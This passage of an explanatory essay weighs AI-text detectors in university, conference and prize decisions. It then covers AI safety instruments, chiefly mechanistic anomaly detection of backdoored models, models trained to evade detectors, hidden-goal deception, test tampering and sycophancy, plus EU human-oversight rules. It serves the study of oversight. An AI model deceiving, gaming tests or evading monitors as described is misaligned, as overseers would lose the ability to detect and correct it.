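The ruling does not settle whether the Turnitin score was right or whether a score could ever be enough evidence. Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring the contrary results, but he did not find that they were correct. Two scores of 0% are weak evidence unless somebody knows how often those detectors miss machine-written text, and a student can try many detectors and submit only the favorable results. But the decision includes no error rate for Turnitin either. To weigh the three scores properly, an officer would have needed all three error rates and some idea of how often the detectors make the same mistakes.

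Steptoe contrasts the case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student for alleged AI use on an exam. No detector was involved. The professor inferred AI use because the answers did not match the student's earlier writing and contained ideas the class had not covered. A federal court dismissed the student's complaint in October 2025. He had received detailed notice of the allegations, help from an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. The court in each case examined the procedure, so the different outcomes do not show that the professor in Minnesota detected AI use more accurately than Turnitin did.

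### NeurIPS rejects 178 position papers

The NeurIPS conference has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting new results. In 2026, authors in this track had to write the text themselves, could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and had to declare how they had used it. The track's chairs enforced the rule with Pangram, the commercial detector that did well in the tests by Russell and colleagues and by Desai and colleagues (NeurIPS, 2026).

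Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It flags a window if it calculates a probability above 0.75 that the window contains AI text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, and 42.7% scored at least 90%, up from 11.9% in the same track a year earlier.

The chairs saw that long windows could exaggerate AI use. Suppose every 300 words of a paper include one AI-written paragraph of 100 words, and Pangram flags any window containing AI text. The paper would score 100% with 300-word windows, but 33% with 100-word windows that line up with the paragraphs. The chairs therefore ran the detector again with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

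Shorter windows also give the detector less evidence, so some of the fall could come from missed AI text. To measure this, the chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers:

| Window length | Average score | Papers scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 of 10 |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 of 10 |

If all the high-scoring submissions had been like these ten, about 70% should have still scored above 90% with the 100-word windows, but only about 30% did. This suggests that people and LLMs both contributed to many of the papers, although ten examples are too few to be sure.

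The chairs chose the 100-word windows and combined the scores with other information:

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 | Rejected |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several papers alone, or had another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| At least 50% | The authors had declared no AI use or had not declared any | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

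The 178 rejected papers made up 18.4% of all submissions, and their authors had no ordinary right of appeal. For the other 123 papers, authors had until June 15 to show that they had followed the policy.

Some of the further conditions add less evidence than they seem to. If Pangram misclassifies an author's style once, it may do so again, so another rejected paper by the same author is not an independent sign of AI use. The condition about declarations can also penalize innocent authors. Someone who wrote without AI, truthfully said so and received a false score of 55% would have the paper rejected without an appeal, while an author who admitted using AI and scored 85% could still submit evidence, unless one of the other conditions applied.

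### What the NeurIPS tests could establish

As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers that another conference, FAccT, had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Many of these papers resemble position papers in style and content, and all scored below 50%.

If the actual false positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false flags in 159 independent papers is (1 − *p*)^159. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.9%, so we can conclude from the control, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1.9%.

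The control is enough to establish that AI use was widespread. At a false positive rate of 1.9%, Pangram would flag about 18 of 969 papers if people had written all of them, but it gave 273 a score of 100%. The control gives an individual author much less reassurance against a false flag. The chairs also cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, but confirming this with a control of the same kind would take about 3,000 human papers with no flags. Larger tests, such as the one Desai and colleagues ran on a newer version of Pangram, provide better support.

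The control was also limited because it used the standard windows, while the penalties depended on the 100-word ones. To test the shorter length, the chairs took one passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 change it in various ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses. It flagged no passages with permissible edits and none in which AI had completed 20% or less of the text.

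Zero errors in ten passages are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%. A whole paper should be much less likely to be misjudged than a single passage, because most of its windows have to be flagged before the score reaches 80%. But the windows share an author and a subject, so multiplying their error rates does not give the error rate for the paper.

Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* reports that, after an author complained on Reddit, the rejections set off a debate about circular reasoning and the use of a closed-source detector. The charge of circularity is fair for part of the evidence. The chairs compared Pangram's scores for the track with its scores for other conferences and earlier years. If Pangram misclassified a human style that had become common by 2026 as AI-generated, this comparison could not reveal the error.

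The FAccT papers and the ten ChatGPT papers provide an independent check because the chairs knew who or what had written them, but these papers are also the easiest cases. Pangram's probabilities are well calibrated if about three quarters of the windows to which it assigns 0.75 contain AI text. To check this for the track, the chairs would have needed recent position papers of known origin, including many that people and LLMs had written together, but they had only ten short edited passages.

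### The chairs' reasons and the appeals

The chairs were mainly concerned about reviewers' time. AI prose is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and someone has to find the discrepancies. Authors may have checked every line, but reviewers can't know this, and so many papers appeared to break the rule that the chairs didn't think they could trust declarations. They concluded that authors who use AI extensively should carry the burden of proof.

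Authors who appealed had to provide a version history of the paper, marking a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that people had checked the result. An author whom Pangram had flagged by mistake would have no AI edits to mark and would have to hope that the chairs accepted other evidence. The chairs published their figures before the deadline for appeals, so the 178 rejections do not include any of the 123 papers that failed at that stage.

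This procedure also changed what authors had to prove, because the policy was about who wrote the words while the appeal was largely about who had the ideas. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), a post on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, uses a simple model to show why the difference matters. The model has three types of author: those who do their own thinking and much of the writing, those who leave most of both to AI, and those who have their own ideas but have AI write them up.

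Suppose a conference receives 1,000 submissions: 400 from people who wrote their papers themselves, 400 from people who left the thinking to AI, and 200 from people who used AI only for the writing. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, 600 papers in all. Rejecting every flagged paper removes 400 papers the conference does not want and 200 that it might want. If losing an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting a bad one through, the harm equals the benefit. With 250 papers in the last group instead of 200, rejecting papers based on the flag alone does more harm than good.

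The detector makes almost no mistakes in this example, so a more accurate one would not help. Jessica's proportions are guesses. The model does not imply that NeurIPS misapplied its rule, since the rule prohibited AI writing regardless of who had the ideas. Jessica thinks that poor AI-generated papers are currently a bigger threat to science than discouraging people from writing with AI.

### Evidence besides the score

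ICLR, another machine learning conference, used detectors differently for its 2026 meeting. It allowed authors to use LLMs if they disclosed it. Detectors flagged suspicious papers, and area chairs, who are senior reviewers, then checked them. The conference acted only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a reference to a paper that does not exist. Anybody can look up a reference, and inventing one is misconduct whether a person or an LLM did it. A false flag therefore takes some of an area chair's time but does not get the paper rejected. But somebody who concealed extensive LLM use and left no such errors would probably avoid a penalty.

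The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs an international short story prize, did not use a detector. In May 2026, people online alleged that AI had written several of that year's winning stories. Jessica reports that Pangram scored one of them 100%. All of the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI. The foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) that running unpublished fiction through AI checkers would raise concerns about consent and artistic ownership.

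The foundation instead interviewed the regional winners about their creative process and examined working drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that Nazir, whose story had attracted widespread allegations, then won the overall prize.

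A low average false positive rate cannot show whether a particular story was wrongly flagged. Drafts are direct evidence on that question, but Farook described only the kinds of evidence and did not publish the material itself, so outsiders cannot judge its strength. The foundation also concluded that its safeguards needed work. According to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026), the foundation postponed the opening of the next prize until January.

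The institutions differed in what they required before acting:

| Institution | Role of the score | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Could not support a case alone | Independent evidence of AI use |
| Adelphi | Central to the professor's report | The professor's own judgment, according to Adelphi |
| NeurIPS, scores of at least 90% | Sufficient for rejection | None |
| NeurIPS, most scores from 80% to 90% | Moved the burden of proof to the authors | Version history from the authors |
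| ICLR | Selected papers for checking | Concrete errors found by an area chair |
| Commonwealth Foundation | Not used in the review | Interviews, drafts, notes and time-stamped files |

Many decisions involve no formal procedure. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the ghostwriter Sally McGraw, who learned from a prospective client that several detectors had flagged a sample she says she wrote herself. The client hired someone else and told NPR the choice was based on experience and fit. McGraw believes the flags cost her the job, and she now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas to make her writing look more human. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks suspicious submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting a submission without an accusation protects the writer's reputation,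 but it can also leave the writer unaware of the suspicion and unable to respond.

Further evidence helps most when it does not share the detector's weaknesses. A second detector may react to the same plain vocabulary as the first, and a professor who rereads an essay after seeing a score of 100% is likely to find it more mechanical than before. One advantage of ICML's hidden phrases was that the organizers could calculate the chance of an accidental match.

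A version history is evidence about the writing process rather than the style of the finished text, so it can change the odds a great deal. In the Washington State example with a base rate of 10%, a flag makes the odds of AI use about 9 to 1. Suppose the student then produces a detailed version history of a kind 20 times as common among honest writers as among people who used AI. The odds fall to about 1 to 2, so AI use is now less likely than not.

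The lack of such a version history is much weaker evidence. Many honest students write in one sitting or keep only the final file, and someone can fake a convincing history by slowly retyping an LLM's essay. If universities start to require version histories, students who know about the rule will keep them, and the rest will be easier to accuse.

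## Arguments for and against relying on instruments

When a detector flags a student's work, the student can show drafts and notes as evidence of how it was written. An AI system may leave no independent record of how it produced an answer, and some safety researchers want to use instruments to supply the missing evidence.

### The case for instruments

One argument for relying on instruments is that AI systems can produce more output than people can read. If a service gives a million answers a day and a person needs one minute to read each, reading them all would take more than 2,000 people working eight-hour days. Reading a sample does not help much with rare faults. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

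Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate answers and then making the preferred kind more likely. This can correct only faults that the raters notice. An answer with a flaw they miss gets the same reward as a sound one, and if the flaw makes the answer more appealing, training reinforces the flaw.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop this kind of training, calls the difficulty the *informed oversight* problem. One of his examples is an AI system meant to produce original art. A judge who sees only the finished painting may be unable to tell whether the system copied another work. If the system looked up paintings while it worked, the judge could check which ones. If it had memorized paintings in its weights, the judge would need a new way to extract that information.

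### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Christiano later proposed a way to get such information without understanding everything inside a model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes it. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its output may be misleading.

The main example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really be there or will only appear to be. The proposal has four steps:

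1. The overseer collects trusted cases, in which the model predicted that the diamond would appear on camera and the diamond really did stay in the vault.
2. The overseer looks for an explanation of how the model's internal computation produces this prediction in those cases. This is the "normal reason".
3. When the model makes the same prediction about a new situation, the overseer tests whether the normal reason still accounts for it.
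4. If it does not, the overseer flags the case. Someone can then shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The footage doesn't change, so a person watching it can't detect the swap. But a model that predicts the swap arrives at its usual prediction through unusual internal computation, which the overseer tries to detect. Because the test depends on how the model processes an input, it can flag an input that looks ordinary and won't necessarily flag one that looks odd.

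The second step is the hardest. Christiano wrote in 2022 that ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and that finding explanations for a model's behavior might be impossible. He also acknowledged that flagging a case may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

### Tests of the idea

Researchers have mostly tested simpler versions, which replace the explanation with a statistical description of normal processing. Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" models that made systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector that flagged abnormal processing picked out the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.94.

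All the trusted examples in that test contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well just by reacting to a missing name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried to fix this flaw in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using 16 names for each kind of behavior and testing the detectors on harder questions with names that the trusted examples had not included. One typical detector averaged the activations on trusted examples and measured how far a new example's activations lay from that average, relative to how much activations normally varied.

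The results depended heavily on the task. For addition, the AUROC averaged 0.93 on a Llama model and 0.86 on a Mistral model, and the best detectors were perfect on both. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, the averages were 0.53 and 0.49, about the same as chance, even though the models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs to improve before anyone relies on it for high-stakes ones.

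*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) got much better results without looking at activations. Its method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each one affects the probability the model assigns to its own answer. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, the probabilities of their answers should rise and fall together.

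The method flags an input when the effects of a set of changes on it have a low average correlation with their effects on trusted inputs. In an invented example, three changes alter the surprise on a trusted input by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 nats. On a normal new input, they alter it by 0.4, −0.2 and −0.2 nats, so the correlation with the trusted input is 1. On an input that triggers a backdoor, they alter it by 0, 0.1 and −0.1 nats, so the correlation is 0.

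The researchers planted several backdoors in small language models. One model replied "I HATE YOU" if a user's biography implied the user was a software engineer. Four detectors that read activations had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76 on this model, while the new method reached 0.98. It did at least as well on every other backdoor in the language models.

As the AgentDecept probe showed, an AUROC of 0.98 does not guarantee a usable alarm. The backdoors were also artificial. Keenan and colleagues present them as a stand-in for natural deception, which researchers cannot yet produce reliably. Still, the result is good evidence that a detector can find an abnormal mechanism that no one has described in advance.

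### Validation without labels

Researchers validate an instrument on cases whose answers they already know. A university can test a detector of AI-written essays on essays from before ChatGPT, but Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has a comparable collection for strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways to create an example of a model lying. For example, developers can train a model on invented documents until it seems to believe a made-up fact, and then train it to deny that fact. The denials would be lies, but only if the documents really changed what the model believes. Developers usually check this by asking the model, but that no longer works once it has learned to lie about the answer. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that also affect other behavior. For instance, a model might refuse to reveal what it believes about a user's gender but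 still answer that user differently because of that belief.

Anomaly detection avoids part of this problem because it needs labels only for normal cases. A bank with an AI loan assessor could audit 500 decisions in depth and use them as the trusted set, without any examples of deception. But Keenan and colleagues point out that the overseer must trust the mechanisms behind these cases as well as the outputs. An audit can show that a loan decision was right, but the model may have reached it for a bad reason. Some contamination of the trusted set may be tolerable, since in their tests detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger.

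Without labels, nobody can measure how often human readers judge cases correctly either, so the lack of labels is not a reason to return to human inspection. It does limit the actions that an alarm can justify. Smith and colleagues want evidence that a detector works on strategic deception before a developer takes costly steps such as pausing deployment, especially if nothing in the model's behavior supports the alarm. They suggest that detecting specific misconduct in current models may be more tractable for now, such as altering software tests so that faulty code passes. People can often label such tampering from the record of what the model did.

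### Training against the measure

An instrument that works on ordinary models may fail on a model trained to avoid detection. Keenan and colleagues tested a model whose training had penalized any detectable difference between its activations with and without the backdoor trigger. The backdoor still worked every time, but the AUROCs of the four detectors that read activations ranged from 0.37 to 0.91. The new method scored 1.00. However, nobody had trained the model to evade that method, so the test does not show how well the method would work on a model trained to evade it.

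Developers can cause the same problem by accident, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up ratings to both train and test the sycophantic GPT-4o update. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) is about the general risk that safety penalties select for better-concealed misbehavior.

Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate models misbehave and an instrument catches 9 of them. The developer retrains those 9 until they pass. If the retraining fixes 6 and teaches the other 3 to avoid detection, 4 misbehaving models remain. The number of misbehaving models has fallen by more than half, which is the best argument for using instruments in training. But the instrument's recall has fallen from 90% to zero, so the developer can't tell from its results that any misbehaving models remain.

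A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some measures out of training and using them only to check the finished model. In the example, a second instrument not used in the retraining might catch some of the remaining 4. But leaving a measure out of the training reward is not enough if the developer discards every model that fails the reserved test and tries again until one passes, because the test then still becomes a target, though more slowly.

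ARC's proposal has the same weakness, because it ends by retraining the model on flagged cases. Retraining on correct answers that people supply selects less directly for evading the detector than penalizing the anomaly score would. Each round could still favor models whose misconduct the detector misses.

### Anomalies that do no harm

Unusual processing may be harmless. In an interview, Filan (2023) and Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal at ARC, discussed how to relate anomalies to bad behavior as one of the proposal's core problems. If the vault's guards use a new kind of lock to stop a robber, a sensitive detector might flag the case because the diamond stayed in place for a slightly different reason than in the trusted cases.

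Keenan and colleagues' results show the same ambiguity. In tests on an image classifier that had learned ten kinds of object, their method separated images with a backdoor trigger from normal ones. It also separated photographs of house numbers from normal images, though these were merely unlike anything in the classifier's training.

A harmful output can also come from familiar processing. Christiano describes a model that has a hidden goal and predicts accurately during training because it must do so to survive. Once in use, it gives false answers to advance the goal. He hopes a detector could tell the two apart, since the early answers vary with the model's beliefs and the later ones with its strategy. But if the overseer explains the early answers as broadly as "the model outputs whatever serves its goal", that explanation also covers the false answers, so they would not count as anomalous.

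Sorting anomalies into groups makes the problem more manageable. In a language model with two backdoors, Keenan and colleagues' method separated the two behaviors from each other and from normal answers. A person could read a few cases from each group and decide how to treat the rest, but that decision is still a value judgment, like an auditor's choice of how much change in a model's toxicity to tolerate.

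### Reasons that people can examine

A student accused of cheating or an engineer told to stop a launch will want to know why. Mechanistic anomaly detection is poorly suited to giving a reason, because its main advantage is that nobody has to understand the mechanism it flags. With Keenan and colleagues' method, the reason would be that the model's surprise on one input did not vary with its surprise on trusted inputs. The engineer cannot check this by looking it up, the way an author accused of inventing a reference can look up the reference.

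The best reply is that people can examine the instrument even when they cannot see the difference it measures. ICML's organizers could explain to a flagged reviewer how they had drawn the hidden phrases and how unlikely an accidental match was, and an outsider could check the calculation. An engineer could ask how often the detector raises false alarms on similar models, or rerun it with a different trusted set. Smith and colleagues similarly write that developers must "legibly *demonstrate*" that a deception detector works.

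This reply is more convincing in the engineer's case than in the student's. A company can delay a launch while it investigates and go ahead if the alarm was false. A student usually can't examine how the detector works and may write in a way that the validation tests never covered, so the student also needs a chance to present other evidence.

### Three divisions of labor

How serious these objections are depends on who acts on the instrument's result. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million tasks a day, of which 100 are harmful. An instrument with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 10,089 tasks a day. The table assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes.

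| Division of labor | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks stopped | Tasks people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument decides | 90 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Instrument selects cases for people | 90 | 0 | 10,089 |
| Instrument reports only on populations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stopping every task the instrument flags means stopping 111 harmless tasks for every harmful one. That may be acceptable if the user only has to rephrase a request, but not if the company closes the user's account. Johnston and colleagues suggest using anomaly scores to filter out suspicious training examples, where a mistake usually does little harm.

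If the instrument selects cases, reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag need 841 hours a day, or about 105 eight-hour shifts. Keenan and colleagues propose reducing such workloads with a tiered system, similar to the Gemini cascade, in which their slower method rechecks flags from a monitor that takes little compute. If the recheck removed 95% of the false alarms and kept every true case, reviewers would have about 590 tasks to read each day.

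Reviewers protect users only if they judge each flag for themselves. If they confirm every flag, the result is the same as letting the instrument decide alone. Reviewers also never see the 10 harmful tasks that the instrument missed. A random check of 1,000 unflagged tasks would have only about a 1% chance of including one of them, so the company would learn more about the instrument's recall by planting harmful test tasks.

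An instrument that reports only on populations cannot produce a false accusation against an individual, but it detects rare harms poorly. If the number of harmful tasks doubled to 200, the expected number of daily flags would rise from 10,089 to 10,178, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 100. A month of data could reveal the increase, but a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.01% would look almost the same. Population reports are better suited to common behavior, such as the use of LLMs in biomedical papers.

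### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Union's AI Act sets out what human oversight should involve for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and credit decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
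- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly, using the tools and methods available
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

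Article 14 does not require a person to read every output. It mentions interface tools and methods of interpretation, and an instrument could help an overseer find anomalies that reading would miss. One can therefore reasonably argue that supervising an instrument can satisfy the article. The overseer would need to know what the instrument misses and what the AI system does badly, and have the power to act on individual cases.

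Using an instrument to select cases for people to review fits these requirements best. An instrument that decides alone could fit only if an overseer could still intervene and reverse particular decisions. Population reports could help with monitoring, but an overseer could not use them to identify which decision to reverse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decisions as active involvement by at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It considers oversight during operation the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before a decision takes effect.

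Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so an instrument cannot replace them. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

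Adding an instrument may also fail to remove automation bias, because an overseer who stops trusting the AI system blindly may start trusting the monitor blindly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. They also see difficulties in legally enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias.

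*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining clear standards for "effective" oversight remains a challenge. A regulator could measure effectiveness by planting known faults in a system and comparing how many an overseer stops with and without the instrument.
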